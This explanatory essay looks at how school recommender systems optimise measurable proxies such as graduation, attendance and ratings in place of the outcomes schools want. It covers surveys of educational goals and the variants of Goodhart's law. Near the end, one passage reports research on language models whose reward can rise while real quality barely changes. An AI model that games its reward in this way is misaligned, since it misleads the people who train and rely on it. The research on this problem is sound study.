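# What school recommenders optimise: the gap between the measured target and the outcome a school wants

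## What school recommenders do and how their targets are chosen

Schools and education authorities use software to help make many decisions. Some programs estimate which pupils may drop out or propose attendance targets for a whole school. Others plan bus routes, pick a pupil's next exercise or answer a head teacher's questions. A recommender here means any system whose output suggests a choice to a person. Developers build each one to predict or improve something a computer can count, usually as a proxy for something the school cares about more but that is harder to count. In the United States, such tools now affect discipline, grading, placement and school safety, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026), and many districts lack the capacity to check vendors' claims.

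### An invented district

A hypothetical district has 6,000 pupils in ninth grade, the first year of a four-year American high school, and its board wants them to do well in life. The district records whether each pupil earned a diploma within four years, but not how their lives turn out afterwards. An analyst uses the records of earlier year groups to train a model that predicts on-time graduation from ninth-grade attendance, grades and suspensions. The model then gives every current ninth-grader a probability of not graduating on time. The district has enough counsellors for 600 pupils, so the analyst sets the cut-off at 0.27, which yields about 600 names. Each September the schools receive a list, and a counsellor telephones the families on it.

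Five links connect the board's wish to the telephone call:

intended outcome → proxy → prediction target → decision rule → action

Doing well in life is the intended outcome, which is what the school or the people affected want to happen, whether or not anyone measures it. On-time graduation is the proxy, the measurable quantity used in its place. The prediction target, also called the label by programmers, is narrower still. It is the yes or no recorded in the database, which depends on the rule the clerks followed for pupils who moved away or needed a fifth year. "Above 0.27" is the decision rule, and the telephone call is the action.

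Someone made a choice at every step. The board could have picked college enrolment, or employment at twenty-five if it had been willing to wait and pay for a survey. The analyst could have counted a fifth-year graduate as a success. The figure of 0.27 came from a staffing budget and does not mark the point at which a pupil starts to need help. The same list could have gone to a tutor or a truancy officer.

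### The same choices in working systems

Educators call a system like the district's an early warning system, and 52 percent of US high schools had one in the 2014–15 school year. The systems in use differ in exactly the choices the hypothetical analyst had to make.

In Massachusetts the target changes with the pupil's age. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Early Warning Indicator System (EWIS)*, updated in August 2026, rates children in grades 1 to 3 on their risk of missing the reading standard at the end of third grade. For grades 7 to 9, the target is passing every ninth-grade course. For the oldest pupils, it includes staying in college from the first year to the second. The system uses the same three risk labels (high, moderate and low) for younger and older pupils, even though the labels refer to different outcomes.

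States also differ in the data their models use. *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* (Clausen, Stoddard and Hill, 2026) describes a model that uses attendance, suspensions, grades, credits and changes of school, and leaves out race, poverty, disability and language status. Kentucky's dropout score uses demographics and guardian involvement as well as grades and attendance, according to the Kentucky Department of Education's *Targeted Interventions*. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce (2026) runs two risk models side by side and plans a third.

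Montana's decision rule flags a pupil as "at risk" above a dropout probability of 0.15 and as "extremely at risk" from 0.35. By the model's estimate, a pupil at 0.16 is more than five times as likely to stay as to leave. A threshold that low may be sensible if the help is cheap and harmless, but it is a poor one if the flag carries a stigma. The state doesn't prescribe what follows a flag, and in many Montana schools the principal decides which interventions come first.

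### Other kinds of recommender

Early warning systems are risk scores, which estimate each person's chance of some recorded event. A comparison-based target instead measures a school against other schools. England's system, described in the Department for Education's *Attendance reports using similar schools* (2025), finds the 20 schools most like a given school on factors that matter for attendance and identifies areas where at least a quarter of them do better. Attendance is a proxy here, because the Department's *Education secretary sets roadmap to improve attendance levels* gives children's opportunity in life and their future earnings as the reasons for improving it.

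Route planners assign pupils to stops and stops to buses. They minimise cost within the limits the authority sets, such as the longest permitted ride.

Lesson recommenders suggest what to study next. A common method is collaborative filtering, which offers pupils activities liked by others who gave high ratings to the same activities as they did. Online shops and film services use the same method, and school recommenders seem to have adopted their targets along with it. Askarbekuly and Luković (2024), in *Learning Outcomes, Assessment, and Evaluation in Educational Recommender Systems*, reviewed 28 journal papers and found that the most common target was relevance as judged by users' ratings. Fewer than half of the papers optimised any measure of learning. Rüdian (2026), in *Personalization in Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics*, examined 234 conference papers on systems that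 adapt to individual learners, and only 60 of them measured an effect on learning outcomes. The two reviews found much the same gap in separate sets of papers, since the first excluded conference papers and the second covered only those. Both describe published research, and commercial products may differ. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) notes that even when researchers aim at learning, they commonly use the final grade to measure educational value.

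AI tutors choose problems and give hints, and many of them use a predicted score, such as the chance that the pupil will get the next question right. Teachers and administrators also ask general chatbots for advice, although these are not school products. Developers tune the chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so user approval is one of their targets. The people who gave the ratings may have known nothing about schools.

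### How people settle on a target

Textbook measurement starts from a concept. A psychologist decides what "mathematical ability" means and then writes an exam to measure it. Data scientists mostly go the other way, from the records that happen to exist to a question those records can answer. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen of them, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had picked their prediction targets. (Bricolage is the French word for making do with what is at hand.)

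The interviewees cared about validity, but they traded it against simplicity, cost, ease of transfer between sites and, above all, how well a model could predict the target. Several were unwilling to compromise on predictive performance. One used a minimum AUROC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead. The AUROC, a standard measure, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen pupil who will drop out above a randomly chosen pupil who won't, so random guessing scores 0.5. Validity has no such single measure, and Guerdan and colleagues think this is probably why the interviewees compromised on it more easily.

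When a target was hard to predict, some people replaced it. A health researcher trying to predict heart complications of diabetes switched to kidney function because the available blood measures tracked it better. Others borrowed a target from an earlier project. An education analyst gave up a fuller measure of pupils' "engagement" after engineers and product managers distrusted it because it contradicted their belief that a new feature had worked. The risk is that people keep a target partly because it is easy to predict.

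A substitute measure can also work well. One team wanted to know whether changes to its software had helped weak readers, but had proper test scores from only a few schools. It used performance on an early lesson instead and checked that measure against the scores it did have. The researchers recruited the study's fifteen participants through their own professional networks, so the study can't show how common any of these habits is. It does show that competent people with good intentions end up with imperfect targets for ordinary reasons.

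In *Reimagining the machine learning life cycle to improve educational outcomes of students*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked fifteen education specialists to examine published machine-learning papers about education. Ten objected to relying on a single number, such as the on-time graduation rate. One said that researchers favour short-term outcomes because "there is better data about them".

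### What training does, and what accuracy leaves out

Training a model means searching for the formula that makes the smallest errors on past cases. For each former pupil, the program has some inputs and a label. It computes a prediction, compares it with the label, and adjusts the weights on the inputs to reduce the average error slightly. It repeats this many times. The analyst then tests the finished formula on pupils whose records were not used in training. England's attendance model, for example, predicts an individual pupil's attendance with an average error of about five percentage points.

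A single accuracy figure can mislead even as a measure of prediction. If 90 percent of the invented district's 6,000 pupils graduate on time, a program that predicts "will graduate" for everybody is right about 5,400 of them but identifies none of the 600 who may need help.

A more serious problem remains even when the model predicts well. The held-out pupils have the same kind of label as the others, so the test measures only how well the model predicts that label. Passi and Barocas (2019) point out in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that when the training and test labels share a flaw, the analyst can't see the model's mistakes. Hardt and Recht (2021) explain in their machine learning textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, that more data won't help, because it only makes the model better at reproducing the flawed target.

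An interviewee in *Measurement as Bricolage* described an essay-scoring tool that their team had tuned to the field's most prominent measure of agreement with human markers. The tuned model was more accurate but almost never awarded the top mark of six, and pupils made 30, 40, even 60 attempts at an essay to try to get one. The team switched to a different measure.

Sometimes the target is measured well but the purpose of predicting it is questionable. Passi and Barocas describe "financial-aid leveraging", in which a university predicts how large a discount each applicant needs to enrol. Instead of giving one poor student a $20,000 scholarship, it can split the money among four richer ones who will pay the rest of the fees, and come out $240,000 ahead over four years. The predictions may be excellent, but their accuracy doesn't show whether anyone should want them.

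### Correlation, standard deviation and the randomised trial

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. Researchers can check it by testing whether the measure correlates with other signs of the same concept. Correlation ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line; at 0, they have no straight-line relation; at −1, one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. A correlation describes a particular group at a particular time, and it does not show that one quantity causes the other. For example, pupils with good attendance graduate more often, but a settled home may cause both.

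The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If a test has an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of pupils score between 400 and 600. Researchers often report a programme's effect in standard deviations so that readers can compare results from different tests. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would lift a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

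Neither number measures whether the invented district's telephone calls do any good. The district needs to know the treatment effect, which is the difference an action makes to a person's outcome. If Y(1) is a pupil's outcome with the call and Y(0) is the same pupil's outcome without it, the effect is Y(1) − Y(0), and nobody ever observes both. Old records are a poor substitute because past decisions shaped the outcomes in them, which is called decision dependence. For example, a pupil who graduated because a teacher helped in 2019 is recorded in the same way as any other graduate.

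A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which pupils to call. The district tosses a coin for each of its 600 names and calls only the pupils who get heads. With enough pupils, the two groups start out alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded. If 70 percent of the called pupils and 62 percent of the others then graduate on time, the best estimate of the average effect is eight percentage points. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomised trial in which data-driven advising raised graduation at Georgia State University by seven points. It also cites a non-randomised study of Wisconsin's dropout score that suggested weak effects or none.

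The contrast fits the findings of *Lost in Translation* (2022), the preprint of the interview study by Liu, Wang and colleagues, in which twelve of the fifteen education specialists raised the gap between predicting and helping. "You don't improve things by predicting them better," one professor said. But a trial also depends on the choice of proxy. If the district's trial records only diplomas, it can show that the calls produce diplomas but not how the pupils' lives went.

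Where no one has run a trial, researchers can audit a system already in use by comparing its output with outcomes it was not built to predict, or by looking for its effects.

### Wrong from the start, or wrong under pressure

A target can be wrong before anybody acts on it. Many of the district's graduates might leave unable to read a work contract, which would make the diploma a poor sign of their prospects from the start. Or the diploma might be a fair sign of prospects, but the pupils at highest risk might be the ones a telephone call helps least. In both cases the fault is in the choice of target, and an audit could find it on the first day, before anyone has cheated or even reacted to the list.

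Now suppose instead that the diploma was a good sign, and that the superintendent ties principals' pay to the graduation rate. Schools start offering quick make-up courses and passing borderline pupils more readily. The rate rises, but the pupils' prospects stay the same. Goodhart's law describes this pattern by saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a person or program selects or acts to raise a proxy, weakens or reverses the proxy's link to the intended outcome. This can happen without dishonesty, since a lesson recommender that tries thousands of sequences and keeps the ones with the most clicks will favour whatever draws clicks, whether or not it is instructive.

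A target that was wrong from the start and a Goodhart effect require different evidence and different remedies. The first kind of target needs replacing, and old records may be enough to show that it is wrong. Old records are weak evidence against a Goodhart effect, because a measure that tracked the outcome closely when nobody's pay depended on it may stop doing so when pay does. To detect a Goodhart effect, researchers have to compare the link between measure and outcome before and after the pressure began, or vary the pressure in an experiment. Replacing the measure may help for only a few years if the same pressure then falls on the new one. A single system can have both faults, and a district that kept no records from before the bonus scheme will struggle to tell them apart.

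## Surveys: what parents, pupils and staff want from schools

Judging how far a target misses the intended outcome requires knowing what that outcome is. Surveys can help establish this, but people say they want nearly every goal when asked about them one at a time. Education Next's *The Year in Public Opinion on U.S. K–12 Education Policy* compiles American polls from 2024, including one in which adults rated possible purposes of schooling up to eighth grade. Between 82 and 86 percent called each of five purposes very or extremely important: core subjects, getting on with others, independent thinking, citizenship and skills for work. Schools can't plan a timetable from answers like these, nor can analysts pick a prediction target, so surveys that make people trade one goal off against another are more useful.

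### A hundred points and eight goals

*Grading Education* (Rothstein, Jacobsen and Wilder, 2008) proposed a new way of holding American schools to account. Rothstein and Jacobsen had already surveyed the public and its officials about what schools should answer for, using a method described in *A Test of Time* (Rothstein and Jacobsen, 2007). Each person divided 100 points among eight goals according to how much each goal should count in an accountability system, the rules by which governments judge schools. The software shuffled the questions and asked people to revise their answers until the points added up to 100. Rothstein and Jacobsen fixed the total because most people would say yes to both more arts and more history, but might answer differently if told that one had to take time from the other.

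*Balance in the Balance* (2009), published by the educators' association ASCD, gives the average allocations of 1,297 adults, 377 school board members and 191 state legislators.

| Goal | Public | Board members | Legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic academic skills | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| Critical thinking | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Social skills and work ethic | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Physical health | 12 | 9 | 9 |
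| Emotional health | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| Preparation for skilled work | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Citizenship | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Arts and literature | 8 | 9 | 9 |

"Basic academic skills" here includes science, history, civics, geography and a foreign language as well as reading, writing and maths. Reading and maths scores, on which federal law judged schools at the time, therefore cover at most 19 of the public's 100 points and at most 23 of the legislators'. A better exam that also measured critical thinking would cover 34 and 41 points respectively. District superintendents also gave basic skills and critical thinking less than half their points combined. The Economic Policy Institute's *The Goals of Education* (2006) describes the legislators' and board members' answers as curious, since both groups had spent two decades setting up systems that tested little except basic skills.

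The weights also give a rough exchange rate between basic skills and the other seven goals. Suppose a school raises basic skills by one standard deviation, but the time this takes lowers results on each of the other goals by d standard deviations. On the public's weights, the overall change is 0.19 − 0.81d, which is zero when d is about 0.23. At d = 0.25, the trade would be a small loss on the public's weights and a small gain on the legislators'. This calculation assumes that a point represents the same size of improvement on every goal, but respondents were not told this.

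Defenders of testing reply that basic skills come first because pupils need them to reach any other goal. If they are right, a reading score matters more than its share of the points suggests. *Balance in the Balance* answers that this argument makes no sense for some goals, such as physical fitness. For others, it depends on correlation. If pupils who read well also tend to reason well and work hard, a reading score is also evidence of progress towards goals the test leaves out. The points can't show whether this is so, because they measure how much people value each goal, not how closely the goals are correlated.

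### Ranking goals and ranking graduates

In 2022, the think tank Populace surveyed 1,010 American adults about 57 possible priorities for schools. It used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between bundles of features and their choices are used to estimate how much each feature matters to them. *College Readiness Shouldn’t Be a Top Priority for K-12 Anymore, Survey Shows* (Stanford, 2023) reports that practical skills such as managing money and cooking came first. The rest of the top five were critical thinking, character, individual support, and basic reading, writing and arithmetic. Preparing pupils for college had fallen from 10th in 2019 to 47th. Yet respondents believed other people would rank it third, so a board relying on its impression of public opinion could badly misjudge what the public wanted.

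Basic skills ranked 4th, but judging pupils by standardised tests ranked only 49th, according to the press release in eLearning Inside's *Populace Study Reveals Crisis of Confidence in American Education* (2023). People can want schools to teach the skills a test measures without wanting pupils to be judged by it. Ranks don't show how far apart the items are, and the gap between 1st and 4th may be tiny.

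A survey of parents seems at first to contradict this. In *Who Homeschools and What Does 'Success' Mean to Them?*, Watson and Lee (2025) showed 3,191 American parents six pairs of invented high-school graduates with randomly assigned characteristics, and asked which graduate in each pair, if either, was "successful". Test scores mattered most. Parents were 21 percentage points more likely to choose a graduate with above-average scores than one with below-average scores. Among parents who didn't homeschool, a place at a prestigious university added 16 points compared with no college. Active community involvement added 14, strong literacy and numeracy 10, and active religious involvement 8.

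Those five effects add up to 69 points, and test scores account for 30 percent of that total. So even in the survey where test scores counted most, most of what parents counted as success was something other than test scores. The 30 percent also depends on the survey's design, because test scores ranged from below average to above average, while the literacy and numeracy scale started at average and so had less room to make a difference.

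The two surveys also asked different questions. Populace asked what schools should put first, and Watson and Lee asked what a successful young person looks like. A parent can see a high score as a sign of a capable graduate and still not want the school to prioritise raising scores.

Other experiments suggest that parents treat scores as one clue among several. Rury and Kalil (2026), in *Interpreting Performance*, gave 2,079 American parents hypothetical grades and test scores that sometimes conflicted, and asked how much they would invest in the child. The parents responded to both but put more weight on grades. Haderlein (2021), in *How Do Parents Evaluate and Select Schools?*, found that parents gave more weight to pupils' current achievement when rating a school's quality, and more weight to pupils' progress when choosing between schools. A developer who asked parents which measure to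 optimise could therefore be told either achievement or progress, depending on whether the question was about rating schools or choosing one.

### What people do when the costs are real

All of these choices were hypothetical. Two surveys from Singapore come closer to choices with real consequences, because families there face a national exam, the Primary School Leaving Examination, that affects which secondary school a child attends.

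*Most S'pore parents see kids' tuition as necessary* (Chelvan, 2026) reports a poll of 2,002 parents and 2,005 young adults. Among the parents, 72 percent said they would like to ease the pressure over schoolwork but worried that their children would then fall behind others in the exam. Three in four thought private tuition necessary, and families spent a median of 600 Singapore dollars a month per child on it. Some 77 percent said they would ease off if a secondary place were guaranteed without the exam. EveryChild.SG, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for such a guarantee, so the wording deserves some caution.

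Tushara (2026), in *More Singapore parents value non-academic development but stress over children's future*, reports similar findings from a separate Institute of Policy Studies study of 1,500 parents in Singapore. Parents increasingly valued broader development, yet their median monthly spending on tuition had risen from 242 to 500 dollars since 2016, after adjusting for inflation. More than eight in ten also thought the exam necessary for assessing pupils fairly. Similarly, YouGov's *Where do the English public stand on the government's curriculum announcements?* reports that 95 percent of adults in England want schools to teach money management, while 66 percent oppose making a spelling and grammar test for eleven-year-olds optional.

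Parents can mean what they say and still spend on tuition, because they face what Kwan Jin Yao, an academic who reviewed the EveryChild.SG report, called a collective-action problem. If places go to the highest scorers, a family that stops paying for tuition moves its child down the queue. If every family stopped together, the order might barely change, and everyone would have more money and free time. Each family's spending is a sensible response to the others' spending, so it is poor evidence of what any of them would choose for all children. A recommender trained on what parents buy would learn how they respond to competition rather than what they want from schools.

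Kwan also pointed out that the poll had not asked current pupils. They are largely missing from the other surveys too, which tend to reach young people only after they have left school. American Compass' *Failing on Purpose Survey* polled 1,000 parents and 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 30, who wanted less focus on college and more on building decent lives. Staff are represented mainly by superintendents and elected board members. Pollsters have asked school staff in England about attendance reports, but not about what schools are for.

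### Two philosophical accounts

Surveys record what people want from schools but provide no reason why those wants should count. Philosophers of education have tried to say what schooling is for without relying on majority opinion.

Gert Biesta, in *Good Education in an Age of Measurement* (2010), says education has three functions. Qualification equips pupils with knowledge and skills. Socialisation brings them into existing ways of living, such as the habits of a profession or a democracy. Subjectification helps them become independent people who can take their own position on those ways of living and sometimes refuse them.

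Exams can measure much of qualification, and behaviour records give some sign of socialisation. No target can capture subjectification, because a school that decided in advance how an independent person should turn out, and rewarded pupils for matching that description, would be socialising them. On this account, some of the gap between target and outcome would remain even with better data. The functions can also conflict. A program that picks every exercise may qualify a pupil faster but give them less practice at deciding what is worth learning.

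Harry Brighouse, Helen Ladd, Susanna Loeb and Adam Swift, two philosophers and two social scientists, are more open to measurement. In *Educational Goods* (2018) they define educational goods as the knowledge, skills, attitudes and dispositions that help people to flourish and to contribute to the flourishing of others. These goods support six capacities: economic productivity, personal autonomy, democratic competence, healthy relationships, treating others as equals, and personal fulfilment. They also consider how fairly schools distribute these goods, and they treat the enjoyment of childhood as a separate value, so a year of anxious cramming is a loss to the pupil even if it brings benefits later.

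Researchers could look for evidence on most of these capacities in adults' earnings, voting or health, and in surveys of children now. Test scores bear mainly on the first capacity. The four authors want decision-makers to identify the values at stake, judge how each option affects them and then weigh the results. A single score would have the weights built in beforehand, out of sight. For the invented district, their approach would mean several measures and an argument among board members. Biesta's would also mean leaving some of the purpose unmeasured on principle.

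### Whose goal

Averages can hide disagreement. The public's average of 19 points for basic skills could come from everyone giving about 19, or from a quarter of people giving 46 and the rest giving 10. The Fordham Institute's *What Parents Want* classed 36 percent of American parents as pragmatists, who look for job-related programmes, 24 percent as "Jeffersonians", who want citizenship and leadership taught, and 23 percent as "test-score hawks". In the Populace survey, Asian respondents ranked preparation for college 9th, Black and Hispanic respondents 22nd and White respondents 46th. Lee and Watson's *Parent Perspectives on School Choice* found that high-income parents favoured a prestigious university more than others did, and that conservative and religiously active parents favoured religiosity. Priorities also vary with the pupil's age. In EdChoice's polls from the summer of 2025, American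 adults were most likely to call core subjects extremely important up to eighth grade, and job skills after that.

Differences by political party are less clear. Brookings' *Comparing what parents and the public—and Democrats and Republicans—want from schools* asked 1,264 people to choose one of three goals. It found that parents and the wider public answered similarly, but Republicans were more likely than Democrats to put each pupil's private success first. *The Purposes of Education*, which surveyed 19,032 Americans about seven purposes, found fairly small differences between the parties.

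When groups differ, a vote may fail to produce a winner. Suppose the invented district's parents fall into three equal camps. The first ranks jobs first, then citizenship, then test scores; the second ranks citizenship, then scores, then jobs; and the third ranks scores, then jobs, then citizenship. Two thirds then prefer jobs to citizenship, two thirds prefer citizenship to scores, and two thirds prefer scores to jobs. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of circle in the eighteenth century. Averaging points avoids the circle, but somebody must decide whose points to count. Some goals also conflict even when there is time to teach both. A school that teaches children to question every belief they inherited may disappoint parents who want them to keep the family's faith.

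Schools may have no single true goal, so the gap between the target and the goal depends on whose goal is used. This choice matters because two reasonable targets can put different pupils on the counsellors' list.

A defender of measurement can accept all of this and answer that schools must choose anyway. The district has 600 telephone calls to make and has to decide who gets them. If it publishes graduation as its target, a parent can object at a board meeting that the figure excludes fifth-year graduates or doesn't measure reading. If a principal picks the names by feel, the choice still depends on some ranking of goals, but nobody can see that ranking to object to it.

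In a survey reported by Education Week (2011), about 900 American school board members ranked "help students fulfill their potential" first among six goals. The Ohio School Boards Association's *The Purpose of Public Education and the Role of the School Board* describes the dispute that followed. Critics wondered whether boards were choosing goals that can't readily be measured to avoid being judged on results. The National School Boards Association replied that nearly 87 percent of boards thought it shortsighted to define success by achievement alone.

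The defender's reply is a good reason to publish a target but a weaker reason to treat it as the goal, because a published number can crowd out aims that have no number. Publishing more measures would help, and there is a precedent. *Balance in the Balance* reports that the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the American government's sample-based test, originally included seventeen-year-olds who had left school and young adults of about 26. As part of its citizenship test, trained observers also watched pupils solve problems in teams. The programme dropped both groups and the observations in the 1970s to save money.

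## Theory: how pressure on a measure separates it from the goal

Once a district publishes a measure of its goal, people and programs start working to raise the measure. Economists, psychologists and mathematicians have tried to explain when this does and doesn't serve the goal.

### Goodhart's remark and Campbell's

British officials had found steady statistical relationships in financial data and hoped to use them to steer the economy. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Banks and borrowers, who had behaved predictably under the old rules, behaved differently when the rules changed. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the better-known wording about measures and targets two decades later, in an article on audits of British universities.

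The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim in a paper on evaluating social programmes, usually cited in its 1979 version. He wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it is subject to "corruption pressures" and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Achievement tests were one of his examples. He thought that scores could be a good sign of what pupils had learned under ordinary teaching, but that they lost this value when the purpose of teaching became to raise them.

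Campbell made two claims: pressure on an indicator can corrupt the indicator, and it can harm the schooling being measured. Either can happen without the other. A clerk who alters marks makes the indicator less accurate but doesn't change the lessons. When a school drops music to teach more fractions, the schooling suffers even though the fraction scores may be accurate.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote both remarks and argue that people now use "Goodhart's law" for at least four different processes, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The four often occur together but have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

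### Regressional: selection also picks up luck

Suppose a developer has a large library of short lessons and keeps the best 1 percent according to a pilot. Let G be how much a lesson really teaches and M its pilot result:

M = G + noise

The noise is everything else that affected the result, such as which pupils happened to try the lesson and whether it was a Friday afternoon. Let G and the noise be independent, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

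The lessons with the highest M tend to be good, but noise also tends to have raised their scores. Among the top 1 percent by M, M averages about 3.77 and G about 1.88. G makes up exactly half of the average because G and the noise have the same spread and are added with equal weight. If a developer could see G directly and chose the top 1 percent by G, their average G would be 2.67.

| Share of lessons kept | Average M | Average G | Average G if chosen on G itself |
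|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 |

As the selection tightens, the pilot overstates how good the chosen lessons are by a growing amount, but the lessons themselves keep getting better. A school that expected 3.77 would get 1.88, though no other way of using the pilot results would have done better. A second pilot on new pupils would reveal the overstatement. Its noise would be independent of the first pilot's, so the average result would fall to about 1.88.

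The correlation between M and G is also weaker within the chosen group. It is 0.71 across the whole library but only about 0.30 among the top 1 percent of lessons. A researcher who studied only those lessons might wrongly conclude that the pilot had been a poor measure, when the correlation is low because the selected lessons vary so little.

This effect is the mildest of the four. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for some of its noise.

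### Extremal, causal and adversarial

In the extremal case, optimisation pushes the measure beyond the range in which anyone observed its link to the goal. Suppose learning equals h − h²/6, where h is hours of homework per night, and an analyst has accurate records, but only of pupils who do up to an hour. The curve is nearly straight over that range, so the records show almost no trace of the squared term. A line drawn through the two ends of the range predicts a gain of 5 from six hours a night. The true gain is zero, because the benefit peaks at three hours and then declines.

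Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this kind of simplification from a real change of regime, where a different process takes over past some boundary. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Similarly, a school test with a maximum mark may rank pupils well until a class is so well drilled that most of them get full marks, and after that it can't measure further progress.

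In the causal case, a measure can help a school identify strong pupils even though raising the measure would not make pupils stronger. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018), an earlier version of his paper on better metrics, gives the example of pupils who sit near the front of a class and typically get better grades. A teacher looking for a strong pupil can sensibly pick one from the front row. But if the teacher moves the weakest pupils there, their grades will probably change little, and sitting at the front will no longer indicate a strong pupil. A lesson app could make the same mistake. If pupils who complete many units do well because they are diligent, completion is a fair way to find diligent pupils, but splitting the units in half to double the completion count would not make anyone more diligent.

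A subtler version involves two tests whose scores correlate. If a teacher trains pupils in general exam technique, both scores may rise, but they will then probably correlate less closely, because the training has changed one of the factors they share. Manheim and Garrabrant note that pupils may still be better off than before. However, pushing the same measure further is now less valuable.

In the adversarial case, people with their own goals respond to the measure. If the teacher announces that seat position will count towards the grade, pupils will want the front row. Universities that select on school grades give applicants a reason to take easier courses. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who gave her pupils answers to a state basic-skills test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating.

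Such responses make the adversarial case harder to manage than the regressional one, because teachers, pupils and vendors can work to widen the gap between measure and goal, while noise in a pilot doesn't change in response to selection. A school recommender is exposed to all four processes because it selects among options, changes what pupils do and scores people who may find out how the scoring works.

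### When more selection helps, stalls or harms

In the lesson example, tighter selection always raised the average of G, but that result depends on the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examine what happens to the goal as the cut-off on M keeps rising when the discrepancy, M − G, has a different distribution. The answer depends mainly on the tails, meaning how common very large values are.

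With a light tail, such as a bell curve's, extreme values become rare so quickly that most values above a high threshold are only just above it. Values above 2 standard deviations exceed that threshold by 0.37 on average, and values above 4 by only 0.23. With a heavy tail, the average excess grows with the threshold, and a single value can be larger than all the others combined. In one standard example, values above 2 exceed it by 1 on average, and values above 4 by 2.

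Test marks have a maximum, which limits how large an error can be, but minutes logged in an app have no such limit. Suppose 29 pupils in a class of 30 spend 20 minutes on a lesson, and the other pupil leaves it running on a tablet all weekend, logging 2,880 minutes. The class average is then about 115 minutes instead of 20, and a program that ranks lessons by time spent may put this one at the top. Extreme values may distort counts of clicks and attempts in the same way.

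Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise the results for a discrepancy that is independent of the goal.

| Tail of the goal | Tail of the discrepancy | What happens as the cut-off on M rises |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Light | "Benign": M and G lose their correlation among the top cases, but G keeps rising |
| Heavy | Light | No Goodhart effect: M stays informative and G keeps rising |
| Light | Heavy | "Weak": G stays below a ceiling short of its best value |
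| Heavy | Heavy | Depends on which tail is heavier |

The lesson example belongs in the first row. In the third row, a very high M nearly always results from a huge discrepancy, just as a very high average time usually means someone left a tablet on. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that as selection gets stricter, the average of G can rise, then fall, then settle at the level random selection would give. They also derive a rough limit on how strict selection can safely be when the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and the goal has a maximum. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, the limit is the top 49 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and few educational tests correlate that closely even with a second sitting of the same test.

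If the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is independent of the goal, selection is never worse than a random draw, because a better lesson is always at least as likely to clear the cut-off as a worse one. Optimisation can do real harm only if large discrepancies tend to occur with bad outcomes.

That is plausible, since pupils may spend longest on a lesson because it is confusing, in which case the lessons with the most inflated measure also teach least. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse an example with this structure and find what they call "strong" Goodhart, in which G falls towards its lowest possible value. At high cut-offs the average of G is proportional to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the cut-off and b describes the tail of the discrepancy. Doubling the cut-off cuts the average goal to a quarter if b is 3 and to an eighth if b is 4. A larger b means a lighter tail, so in this example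 a lighter tail makes the decline faster. This is the opposite of what a reader might expect from the table, so the way the discrepancy depends on the goal can matter as much as its size.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender. It shows a user an item, represented by a number, and the user answers "higher" or "lower". The user's taste drifts towards the items already shown. The researchers drew 100,000 versions of the recommender, which differed only in how far they moved after each answer, and ranked them with a measure that underestimated the drift. The measure correlated at 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. On real satisfaction, the best version scored 56,539, while the version that came top on the measure scored 986. The researchers say the example is too simple to be compelling evidence about practice. It does show that choosing the top version on a measure with a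 correlation of 0.8 can still give users a very poor one when the recommender changes their tastes and the measure misjudges how much.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found a similar distinction for language models trained on an imperfect reward. When the error in the reward is light-tailed and independent of real quality, optimisation can raise quality without limit. When the error is heavy-tailed, the reward can rise while quality barely changes, even if the trainers penalise the model for departing from its original behaviour.

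A school that uses any of these results faces two limits. First, the results mostly describe what happens as selection becomes extreme, whereas the invented district picks 600 pupils out of 6,000. Second, nobody observes G, so a district can't tell which row of the table applies to it. It can still plot its own measure to see whether a few values are far larger than the rest.

### A teacher with two tasks

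The mathematics of tails takes the discrepancy as given, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shows how a reward can produce one even when the measure is accurate and everyone is honest. Their leading example was the American dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covered.

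In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, t₁, and higher-order thinking, t₂. The authority can measure only the first, and only with some noise:

x = t₁ + noise

It pays a salary plus a bonus that depends on the measured result:

wage = salary + a·x

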